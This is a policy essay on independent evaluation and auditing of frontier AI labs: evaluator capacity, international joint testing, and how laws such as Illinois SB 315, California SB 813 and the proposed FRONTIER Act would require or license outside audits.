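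More money could still help in the longer term, though it would not produce two dozen experienced staff by next spring. Donors could pay for training programmes, or for evaluators to hire promising people before they are fully useful. They could also buy computing power, so that evaluators would rely less on free tokens from the labs.

### What money can't buy

Hiring more staff doesn't give evaluators access to what labs withhold. Open Philanthropy argued that outside evaluators already faced significant limits on access, and that tighter security at the labs would add to them. It thought that continued scrutiny would require new technical systems and agreed procedures for audits. Donors can fund the development of these, but the labs still have to use them.

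Money also can't make a lab publish evidence. METR had four researchers and nearly three months for its study at Anthropic, and staff shortages weren't the study's main weakness. Infobae reports that METR thought the real speedup could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR acknowledged that the redactions left the public relying on its judgment more than was ideal. A larger team would have faced the same redactions. A skeptic told readers that the study "is missing too much", according to Mother Jones, and METR's Ajeya Cotra agreed that the debate urgently needed more and better concrete evidence.

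More resources would therefore close the gap for some kinds of work but not for others. Money can pay for longer tasks, more repeated runs, independent computing power and, probably over a few years, more skilled staff. It helps much less with assessments of a lab's private models and records, and those assessments cover many of the most serious risks.

### Why more organisations might help

A larger METR would still be one organisation with one set of methods, and a second team can catch its mistakes. Suppose a lab has 100 serious flaws and METR finds 60. If another team also has a 60% chance of finding each flaw, and its methods are unrelated to METR's, the two should find 84 between them. But if both overlook the same 30 flaws because they share an idea of what a dangerous model looks like, the second team can raise the total to 70 at most. A new organisation is therefore most useful when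 it recruits different people and uses different methods.

METR's influence makes its mistakes more harmful. Investors as well as researchers study its time-horizon evaluations, which Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani told The Indian Express had been "hugely influential". UK AISI's cyber tests showed a similar rate of progress to METR's software tasks. Because UK AISI used its own tasks, that agreement is stronger evidence than a second estimate from METR would be.

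No single organisation can have every skill. People who can judge whether a model would help someone make a virus seldom know much about how language models work internally. SecureBio covers the first subject and Goodfire the second, each better than METR could without building a new department.

More evaluators would also make it easier for any one of them to refuse bad terms. METR is the only evaluator with employee-like access at Anthropic, and critics have questioned how well it can check a company whose cooperation it needs, as Mother Jones reports. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, no other outside organisation would know the company as well. METR could more easily leave over a restrictive contract if another evaluator could examine Anthropic in its place.

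A wider range of evaluators might also examine harms that current ones neglect. Most of the well-known organisations are in the United States or Britain and concentrate on catastrophic risks. A team in another country is more likely to notice that a model gives dangerous answers in the local language or helps with a type of fraud common there.

### Why more organisations might make things worse

If AI labs choose their own evaluators, having more to choose from gives them more chances to find a lenient one. Kevin Werbach, who directs the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told CNBC that the field of evaluators was "not robust enough right now". Without agreed standards, adding firms might not make it more robust.

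New organisations could also spread scarce researchers too thinly. Twenty-four researchers in one organisation could form four teams of six. If they were split evenly among six organisations, each would have only four, too few to repeat Apollo's pilot at OpenAI. If the new organisations hired their staff from METR and Apollo, the field would have more organisations and directors but hardly any more capacity.

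Labs complain, with some reason, that evaluators duplicate each other's demands. Each evaluator needs a contract, a security check and somebody to answer its questions, and several may ask to interview the same engineers. Labs could reduce the burden by preparing one set of records for all approved evaluators, and evaluators can share tools. METR has published Hawk, its platform for running evaluations at very large scale, as open-source software, and says at least one government unit uses it. A new evaluator that starts with Hawk or UK AISI's Inspect doesn't need to spend its first year building similar tools.

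Each additional evaluator increases a lab's security risk. If each one has a 5% chance of a serious leak in a given year, an invented figure, a lab that works with ten has about a 40% chance of at least one leak. Having evaluators work on the lab's premises would lower the risk, but the lab would have to provide desks and escorts for them all.

These objections are stronger against a large number of similar organisations than against a few specialised ones. Two or three teams that could each run a full assessment of a lab could replicate each other's work. A larger group of teams could specialise in subjects such as biology, interpretability or local languages, with access only to what they need. The labs would still have to give the teams access, and someone other than the labs would need to decide which teams were good enough.

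### The newer evaluators

Some of that growth has begun, with Transluce and Goodfire now working with OpenAI and Accenture's Faculty at Anthropic.

Another newcomer is AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which promotes the four levels of audit assurance that Brundage and colleagues set out. In the encrypted trial on Google's Gemini model, AVERI used prompts from AILuminate, a safety test suite made by the industry consortium MLCommons. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. It then gave Google a confidential report, according to MINT Research, and published no safety score. Outsiders learned that the method could work, but not how safe the model was.

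Singapore's AI Safety Institute also tested Gemini, using private prompts designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. This shows what a national institute can add, because a test written in California would probably miss some of the same problems. Kenya also has an institute, but its experience shows that taking part in international testing doesn't always give an organisation the means to run its own evaluations.

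### Who ran the international joint tests

Government institutes have tested models together three times through what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They ran a pilot in November 2024, tested several languages and cybersecurity in February 2025, and tested AI agents in July 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, published in November 2026, examines what each of the ten member institutes did.

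Sumaya Nur Adan and colleagues used the published reports to make 29 records, one for each institute in each test it joined. The United States didn't take part in the third test. They noted who designed the tasks and the scoring, who ran the models, and who received credit. In all three tests, the institutes that led the work also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Singapore, for instance, led the language test, ran the models in all ten languages on its own platform and wrote the guide that other institutes used to label the answers.

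Among the other members, Australia ran its own tests in both 2025 exercises, and France, South Korea and the European AI Office ran some tests in the exercise on agents. The reports don't show Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three exercises.

Kenya's part in the design grew. In February 2025 its institute labelled answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis for that language. In July it also built new tasks and tools about fraud, phishing and impersonation, and was one of only two institutes outside the leadership to contribute new tasks. But the leading institutes ran the Kenyan tasks and scored the results with their own instruments. Automated marking was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India had no institute in the network, and the Kenyans who were well placed to notice errors in Kiswahili had little control over the marking.

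Adan and colleagues can't tell from published reports whether Kenya and Canada wanted to run models but couldn't, or preferred a smaller role. Canada's case suggests that national wealth isn't the whole explanation. Results from a joint test are also easier to compare across countries if one institute runs everything the same way, which is a reasonable argument for central control regardless of funding.

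Their study of 12 AI evaluation projects in Africa found a similar pattern. African researchers who designed an evaluation but relied on someone else's computing power or model access never had more than partial independence. In the two projects with high independence, they controlled both the design and the resources. One of these, by the Ugandan organisation Sunbird AI, used only about 20 hours on advanced chips for its main experiment, paid for by a foundation grant. Twelve projects are too few for a statistical result, and part of the pattern follows from how the study defines independence. The study also selected well-documented projects, so less visible work may look different.

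More money on the same terms might buy Kenya more translation and more tasks for other institutes to run. Adan and colleagues recommend instead that each participant in a joint test get direct access to the models, lead at least one part of the work and be free to publish its findings. They also want funding that lasts several years, because an evaluator that loses its computing power when a grant ends can't test the next version of the model.

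## Should the law require and license outside evaluation?

METR and Apollo Research work inside labs only by invitation, and a lab can legally decline to renew this voluntary arrangement. Legislators could instead require labs to undergo audits, though labs might still be free to choose their auditors. They could also license auditors, which would determine who is qualified to do the work but wouldn't by itself oblige any lab to hire them.

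By November 2026, Illinois had enacted a law requiring outside evaluation, but it did not license evaluators. California had enacted something close to a licensing system without making evaluation mandatory. A bill in Congress would require outside evaluation and license the evaluators.

### What each measure requires

| Measure | Requirement | Who has to act | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | A yearly outside audit | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | 1 January 2028 |
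| California SB 813 | A system for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs), which no developer has to use | A state agency | By 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Registration with the state | AI auditors | By 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | A pilot with up to five IVOs | The state | Passed in May 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | Model evaluations by qualified outsiders | Companies that sign the Code | AI Act duties began in August 2025 and enforcement in August 2026 |
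| White House Accord | Work with an outside auditor or evaluator | Six companies, as a promise only | Signed in September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | A yearly audit, plus assessments at least every six months by a licensed IVO for the largest labs | Large and very large frontier developers | About a year after enactment for audits, later for IVOs |

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that California and New York already had safety and reporting rules for large developers, but Illinois went significantly further by requiring an annual audit. The law covers models whose training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

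California's SB 813, which became law in September, creates evaluators that labs can choose to use. Under an early version, courts hearing lawsuits over harm from a certified model would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the evidence showed otherwise, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The final summary has no such presumption. Labs therefore have less reason to use the evaluators, but a lenient certificate also can't make it harder for an injured person to win in court. CIO Dive reports that the companion law, AB 1405, sets up a public registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity.

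Connecticut's pilot will assess AI systems against risk standards that the state sets, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must generally have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models, a requirement quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. Signatories to the White House Accord have publicly promised to hire outside evaluators, but the Accord has no legal force.

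The FRONTIER Act is still a proposal. Representatives introduced it on 23 July 2026, and it was in committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

### One lab under the Illinois law

A hypothetical lab has $20 billion in annual revenue. In its safety framework, the published document explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, the lab promises to monitor every AI agent its staff use, but it has left a third of them unmonitored.

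From 2028, the lab would have to hire an auditor every year, and it would choose and pay the auditor itself. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the payment can't depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The Act doesn't define a financial interest. Owning shares would surely count, but it's less clear whether a joint business like Accenture's with Anthropic would. The auditor needs no licence, only demonstrated competence and experience of working with experts in frontier AI safety.

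The lab has to give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but it can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on the lab's premises. The Act mentions materials but not staff or computer systems, so the lab might argue that it doesn't have to let the auditor interview engineers or test the monitor. In this example, the auditor finds the gap in the lab's records anyway.

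The auditor gives its report to the lab. Within 30 days, the lab must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The lab makes the redactions but must describe and justify them. Officials who ask for the report are entitled only to the redacted version.

The lab broke its own framework, so the attorney general could sue it for up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a later violation. The lab takes in $1 million every 26 minutes. The Act gives nobody the power to suspend a model, and it doesn't require the lab to adopt the auditor's recommendations.

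The lab could also weaken its promise. If it rewrote the framework to say it would monitor agents "where appropriate", and published its reasons within 30 days, next year's auditor might find no violation.

### The same lab under the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give this lab two outside examiners. The first is a yearly auditor like the one in Illinois, but with a right of access to staff and systems as well as documents. The second is an IVO, which the bill requires for any lab with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The auditor would check whether the lab had kept its promises, and the IVO would judge whether those promises were good enough. If the lab monitored agents "where appropriate", it might satisfy the auditor but not the IVO.

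The revenue test leaves a gap, because a lab that kept its best models for internal use and had little revenue would not need an IVO, however much it spent.

The lab would choose its own IVO, but only from organisations licensed by an Under Secretary of Commerce. To get a licence, an applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit its methods for approval. The IVO could then ask for any unredacted records, staff interviews or system access reasonably necessary for its work, including for models that the lab uses only internally. It would have to report any significant limit on what it saw.

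At least every six months, the IVO would send its report to the lab and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the lab couldn't keep unfavourable findings from the government. The lab would have 14 days to explain its plan for fixing any problems, and the IVO would then have seven days to judge whether the plan was adequate. Within 30 days of getting the report, the lab would have to send the government a summary that included this judgment, and publish a redacted version of the report.

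The permitted redactions cover a lab's "risk-prevention mechanisms", which include monitors. The public might therefore learn that the IVO had found a serious weakness but not that a third of the agents were unmonitored. The Under Secretary could read the unredacted version and decide whether a redaction was too broad.

The consequences of a bad finding depend on its type. A lab that broke its own framework could be fined up to $1 million for each day the violation continued. The bill also sets daily fines for refusing access or failing to publish a report, but not for leaving a weakness identified by the IVO unfixed. Commerce Department rules, which don't exist yet, could require some repairs.

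If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. If the risk were less urgent, a lab whose safeguards were found inadequate could apparently publish the finding and carry on.

The IVO would have a reason to be strict. It could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and the lab had ignored its advice. Losing a licence would be a severe penalty for a small specialist but a minor one for a large consulting firm. But the bill would also protect the IVO from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which supports the bill, wants verifiers to be "accountable for real-world outcomes", according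 to a statement reposted by Webull.

### How much confidence an audit can give

Two auditors can reach the same favourable conclusion on very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much an auditor has checked and how much it has taken on trust. The table applies them to the imaginary lab's promise to monitor all its agents. The examples in the last column are illustrative.

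| Level | Intended confidence | How an auditor might check the promise |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Some confidence about a particular system, provided the company's information is right | Tests the monitor but accepts the lab's list of the agents it covers |
| AAL-2 | More confidence, including about risks across the company | Compares the list with internal records and interviews the staff who handle alerts |
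| AAL-3 | High confidence that depends on fewer assumptions | Gathers its own evidence of which agents are running |
| AAL-4 | Confidence that the company has not deceived the auditor about anything significant | Also rules out hidden computers and falsified records |

Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the best practice as of January 2026 and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. They want the most advanced companies to reach AAL-2 soon. They don't think AAL-3 or AAL-4 is technically or organisationally feasible yet, so a law could not yet sensibly require proof that a lab isn't hiding something.

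The Illinois law doesn't set a level of access, so an auditor might see a great deal or depend mostly on documents the lab selects. The published report has to describe the auditor's methods, but a lab could advertise that it had passed without mentioning them.

Even a thorough audit can go out of date within days or weeks, because labs keep changing their models and software. Brundage and colleagues want a finding to lapse automatically once its main assumptions no longer hold. The Illinois law has no such rule. The FRONTIER Act would give an IVO seven days to issue a new report after deciding that an earlier favourable finding was no longer valid.

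### What a legal duty would change

METR and Redwood Research could investigate the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI gave them access. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could order an assessment after an incident like this, and a lab that refused access could be fined $1 million a day. When the contract ended, the lab could presumably drop an IVO that had criticised it, but it would have to hire another.

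If the law held every large lab to the same conditions, a careful and open lab would also lose fewer customers to faster rivals. This argument is weaker for a law that covers only some competitors, such as one based on revenue.

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors want uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. But the bill would stop states from passing new laws on third-party audits of frontier developers, as *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out. States would then have less power to improve on a weak federal system. Illinois avoids duplication more gently. A lab can comply with the state's law by meeting a federal one, if the federal audits are at least substantially equivalent.

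Kalkar and colleagues cite a Quinnipiac University poll in which 86% of Americans favoured mandatory independent safety standards for AI developers, even if these slowed development. This is evidence of public support for the principle, but legislators can't use it to choose between systems.

### Immature methods and routine paperwork

A law could force labs to use tests that soon turn out to be poor. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find a notable lack of stable scientific consensus and describe methods for anticipating misuse as immature, partly because a frontier model's capabilities depend on the prompts, tools and other systems it works with. The Illinois law requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but experts have not yet agreed on such standards for frontier AI.

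The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, favours licensing because the law can then require an adequate framework and leave verifiers to develop the tests. The FRONTIER Act would also let the Under Secretary revoke a verifier's licence if new technology made its methods obsolete.

This would keep outdated tests out of the statute, but the statute would still set a standard that nobody knows how to measure. An IVO would have to judge whether a lab's safeguards ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $100 billion in benefits but might cause a $10 trillion disaster. It would pass if the chance of disaster were 0.5% and fail if it were 2%. Current tests can't reliably distinguish between the two, so the result would depend heavily on the IVO's opinion.

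One alternative is to develop the evaluation methods first. The U.S. Senate's *S. 2615* (2025) would have NIST write voluntary guidelines for testing AI systems internally and externally. That would avoid writing bad methods into law, but labs could meanwhile keep evaluators out. The immaturity of the methods is also a much stronger objection to requiring labs to pass a particular test than to requiring them to open their records, because an investigator can discover that a monitor was switched off without a mature science of AI risk.

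Audits may also become routine paperwork. The Illinois system is especially vulnerable because it mainly checks a lab against its own promises, and labs' existing safety policies are often vague. An IVO could avoid the problem by questioning the promises, but a report required every six months could easily end up repeating the previous one with a few numbers updated.

Industry critics have a different complaint. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes an objection to the "aggressive auditing regime" in an earlier draft of the federal bill. Both complaints could be right, because an audit can take up much of a lab's time and still examine the wrong things.

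### Private verifiers or a regulator

Qualified evaluators are already scarce, so a licensing system might begin with very few IVOs. Under the FRONTIER Act, the first licensed IVO with room for a client would start a one-year countdown for every very large lab, even if no other IVO was licensed within that year. The licensing rules could also exclude some of the most experienced organisations. Apollo Research, for example, might have to explain its sales of monitoring software. To widen the supply, the bill would let IVOs subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists, who would face the same conflict-of-interest rules. It would also require the Government Accountability Office to report each year on whether there were enough IVOs and how independent they were.

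A government could test the models itself, as the European AI Office can. An earlier U.S. Senate bill proposed an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. Such an office would share the strengths and weaknesses of the existing government institutes, including CAISI's exposure to political change.

Licensing private verifiers doesn't avoid this problem. The government would still have to judge applicants' methods, settle disputes over redactions, and recognise when an IVO had been too lenient. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a June draft that put CAISI's director in charge of licensing. The July bill gives that job to a new Under Secretary, appointed by the Secretary of Commerce. Either official would need a staff with much the same expertise as the verifiers.

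Governments could also make audits a condition of their contracts, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, with stricter requirements in fields such as health and defence. This would use existing purchasing powers, but it would only affect labs that want those contracts.

### Risks that the laws leave out

The legal texts partly support Kalkar and colleagues' complaint that plans for IVOs concentrate on catastrophic risk. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act both define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. That definition would not cover a chatbot whose bad medical advice killed 500 people one at a time, or a hiring system that unfairly rejected a million applicants.

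The criticism applies less to the other states. California's SB 813 covers expertise in the risks of AI systems and models generally, and Connecticut can choose which risks its pilot examines.

Kalkar and colleagues want an IVO to verify a particular version of a service for a particular use. A favourable finding about a hospital's AI assistant wouldn't carry over to another hospital with different patients, or to the next version of the model. This approach would produce more relevant findings but require many more evaluations. Kalkar and colleagues accept that some systems don't need an IVO, because the developer's own tests or existing rules for the sector may be enough. They also cite a survey whose respondents found IVOs useful mainly where harm could be severe or hard to reverse, or where existing oversight was too weak.

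That is a reasonable test for where to begin, and it favours some harms that the current bills omit. But US regulators already oversee medical devices and enforce laws against discrimination in hiring, even if they struggle with AI. No US regulator has a comparable responsibility for a powerful model that a lab uses only internally.
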